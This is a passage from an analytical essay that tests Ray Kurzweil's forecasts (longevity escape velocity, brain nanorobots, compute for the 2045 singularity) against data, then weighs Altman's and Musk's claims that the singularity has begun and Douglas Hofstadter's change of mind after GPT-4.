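Kurzweil also expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" at about the same time. Beyond that point, each year of research adds more than a year to the time people have left. According to La Nación, he reasons that medical progress now gives people back about four months for each year they live, and that because progress is exponential, this will rise to a full year by 2029.

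U.S. data do not support Kurzweil's starting figure of four months added to life expectancy each year. Life expectancy at birth was 78.9 years in 2014 and 79.0 in 2024, a gain of about a month. At his rate, it would have risen by more than three years. Covid and drug overdoses held it back, but S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found in 2024 that gains had also slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest.

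Kurzweil's prediction would require death rates to fall much faster than they have. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. To stop a person's risk from rising as they grow older, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8% a year. In rich countries the long-run decline has been closer to 1% or 2% a year. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a drug discovered in 2027 would still need trials and could hardly change death rates by 2029.

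Kurzweil has also missed an earlier date for this prediction. In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, he expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year of life every year. Unlike his date for human-level AI, this one has since moved later by nearly two decades.

Kurzweil predicts that in the early 2030s, robots the size of molecules will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to the cloud. Today's closest devices are far cruder. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, uses a surgical robot to insert threads with about a thousand electrodes, while the neocortex has around 16 billion neurons. Its rival Synchron reaches the brain through a blood vessel, but with a metal mesh several centimetres long. Both companies have tested their implants on small numbers of people, mostly to let paralysed patients control a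 computer. Nobody has built a robot that could travel through a brain capillary, read neurons and send out a signal. Even if someone built one tomorrow, safety trials would probably last beyond the early 2030s.

In Kurzweil's account of the singularity, people merge with AI through these robots. If the robots come late, machines might still become vastly more intelligent by 2045, but people would not share that intelligence in the way he promises.

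### The singularity in 2045

Nobody can check the 2045 forecast yet, but Kurzweil's calculation includes an earlier milestone. He expected the new computers built each year in the early 2030s to match all living human brains, at 10²⁶ calculations per second. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, for a total of roughly 1.5 × 10²², or about 1/7,000 of Kurzweil's figure. Epoch AI also found that this total was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach 10²⁶ in 2033.

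This counts all the AI chips in use, whereas Kurzweil counts only the computers made in a single year, a discrepancy AI Impacts noticed in his argument. It makes little difference, because if production doubles every year and a computer lasts four years, the total in use is about twice the latest year's output, and the two measures reach the same level within a year of each other.

Companies are buying so many more chips that the first milestone could still arrive close to Kurzweil's date, even though computing has not become as cheap as he assumed. Extra spending cannot also achieve the second milestone, which is a billion times higher. Unless someone finds a much better way to make computers, the calculation that gave him 2045 will fail.

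That would not settle whether a singularity happens by then, since he also describes it as a profound transformation of human life, or as a millionfold increase in intelligence, the description he prefers in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Nobody knows how to measure such an increase, so someone judging the prediction in 2045 could run into the same trouble as Armstrong's volunteers.

### Claims that it has already begun

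Some technology executives think the singularity has started early. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return. In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that "we have entered the Singularity", in reply to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney. Holz had said he had finished more programming projects over the Christmas holiday than in the previous ten years.

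Altman's idea is fairly close to Kurzweil's. He expects progress to follow a smooth curve that looks steep ahead and flat behind, and he regards AI's help with AI research as an early form of self-improvement. But he conceded that people still died of disease and that robots were not yet walking the streets. He was describing the start of the process, while Kurzweil's date marks a point near the top of the curve, when intelligence has already grown a millionfold. Kurzweil could therefore accept everything in Altman's essay and still place the singularity twenty years later.

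Musk's remark makes a larger claim with less evidence. A programmer who finishes ten years of personal projects over a holiday has seen a large change in one kind of work. Kurzweil's definition requires an irreversible change in human life as a whole, and no such change has appeared so far in economic growth or life expectancy. Both men also run companies that raise money by promising rapid progress, so their statements need support from someone with less to gain.

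### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter has no such interest, and he argued the other side for decades. In 2000 he organised a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, where Kurzweil spoke. In a 2007 interview he compared the ideas of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could separate the two. As late as June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. When he and a colleague asked it for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes.

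A year later, after the release of GPT-4, he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had never expected computers to rival human intelligence soon enough to worry him. Now he thought people were "soon going to be eclipsed", and that AI might become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He found the thought depressing and said it occupied him every day.

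Hofstadter revised his view of Kurzweil's first claim and, to some extent, the second. He had believed that a machine would need something like human concepts and a sense of self before it could use language well, but a network trained to predict words did better than he had thought possible. He did not endorse the law of accelerating returns, the year 2045 or the hope of immortality, and his objections to those are unchanged. That same summer he also complained in The Atlantic that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him.

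Hofstadter's change of mind is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, since he is only one critic, saw the same public systems as everyone else, and may have overreacted to them. But it does count against Appleyard and Floridi's explanation that people hold such beliefs because they are looking for a god or a way to live forever. Hofstadter was looking for neither, and he came to expect machines more intelligent than people even though he badly wanted to be wrong.
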